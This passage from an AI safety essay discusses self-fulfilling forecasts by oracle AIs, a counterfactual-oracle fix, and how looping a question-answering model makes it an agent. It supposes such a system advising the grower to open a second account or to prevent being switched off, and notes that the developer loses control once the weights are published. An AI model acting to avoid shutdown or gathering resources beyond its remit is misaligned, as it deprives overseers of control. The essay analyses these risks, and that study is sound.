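Even a system that has no aims and only answers questions can give a wrong answer or help a criminal. The EU's rule on over-reliance specifically mentions systems that only give information or recommendations.

A less obvious danger is that a forecast can change the outcome it predicts. Suppose thousands of growers read a tool's forecast of whether heating fuel will run short next week. If it predicts no shortage, they buy as usual and the forecast is right 90% of the time. If it predicts a shortage, they rush to buy fuel, which makes a shortage more likely, and the forecast is right 95% of the time. Training that rewards the accuracy of published forecasts will therefore favour predicting a shortage, even though neither the tool nor anyone else wants one.

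Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke proposed in *Good and Safe Uses of AI Oracles* that the developer withhold some answers at random and reward the system only for its accuracy on those. When nobody reads the forecast, the chance of a shortage is 10%, so the system does best by predicting that there won't be one. The developer loses the use of the withheld answers and has to make sure nobody sees them. The method removes the reward for causing a shortage, but it can't stop growers from reacting badly to an honest warning.

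### Putting a tool in a loop

In Mitchell and colleagues' table, a multi-step agent differs from a tool call by a short loop that keeps running the next action until the model's output ends it. Anyone who can query a model automatically can write a similar loop. Suppose the grower's software queries a Scientist AI for the valve setting most likely to keep the plants at 20°C, applies the answer, reads the thermometer and queries again. If the wires were crossed, the readings would soon show it and the answers would change. The whole system therefore passes Kenton and colleagues' test for an agent, although the model inside it only answers questions.

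The aim comes from the question, which the grower can read and change, so it is safer than an aim that nobody knows about. But an honest answer to a question about the best way to raise profits may include opening a second account or keeping the grower from switching the system off. The software could also ask whether the grower would object to an action, and reject any action that failed this check. But somebody has to add the check, and a competitor may leave it out to save time.

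Bengio and colleagues' design could therefore make the model safer without ensuring that the systems people build from it are safe. A developer who wants to keep the model a tool has to control who can run it, whether software can question it automatically and what that software can do with the answers. Once the developer publishes the model's parameters, anyone with a suitable computer can connect it to software that questions it repeatedly and acts on the answers.
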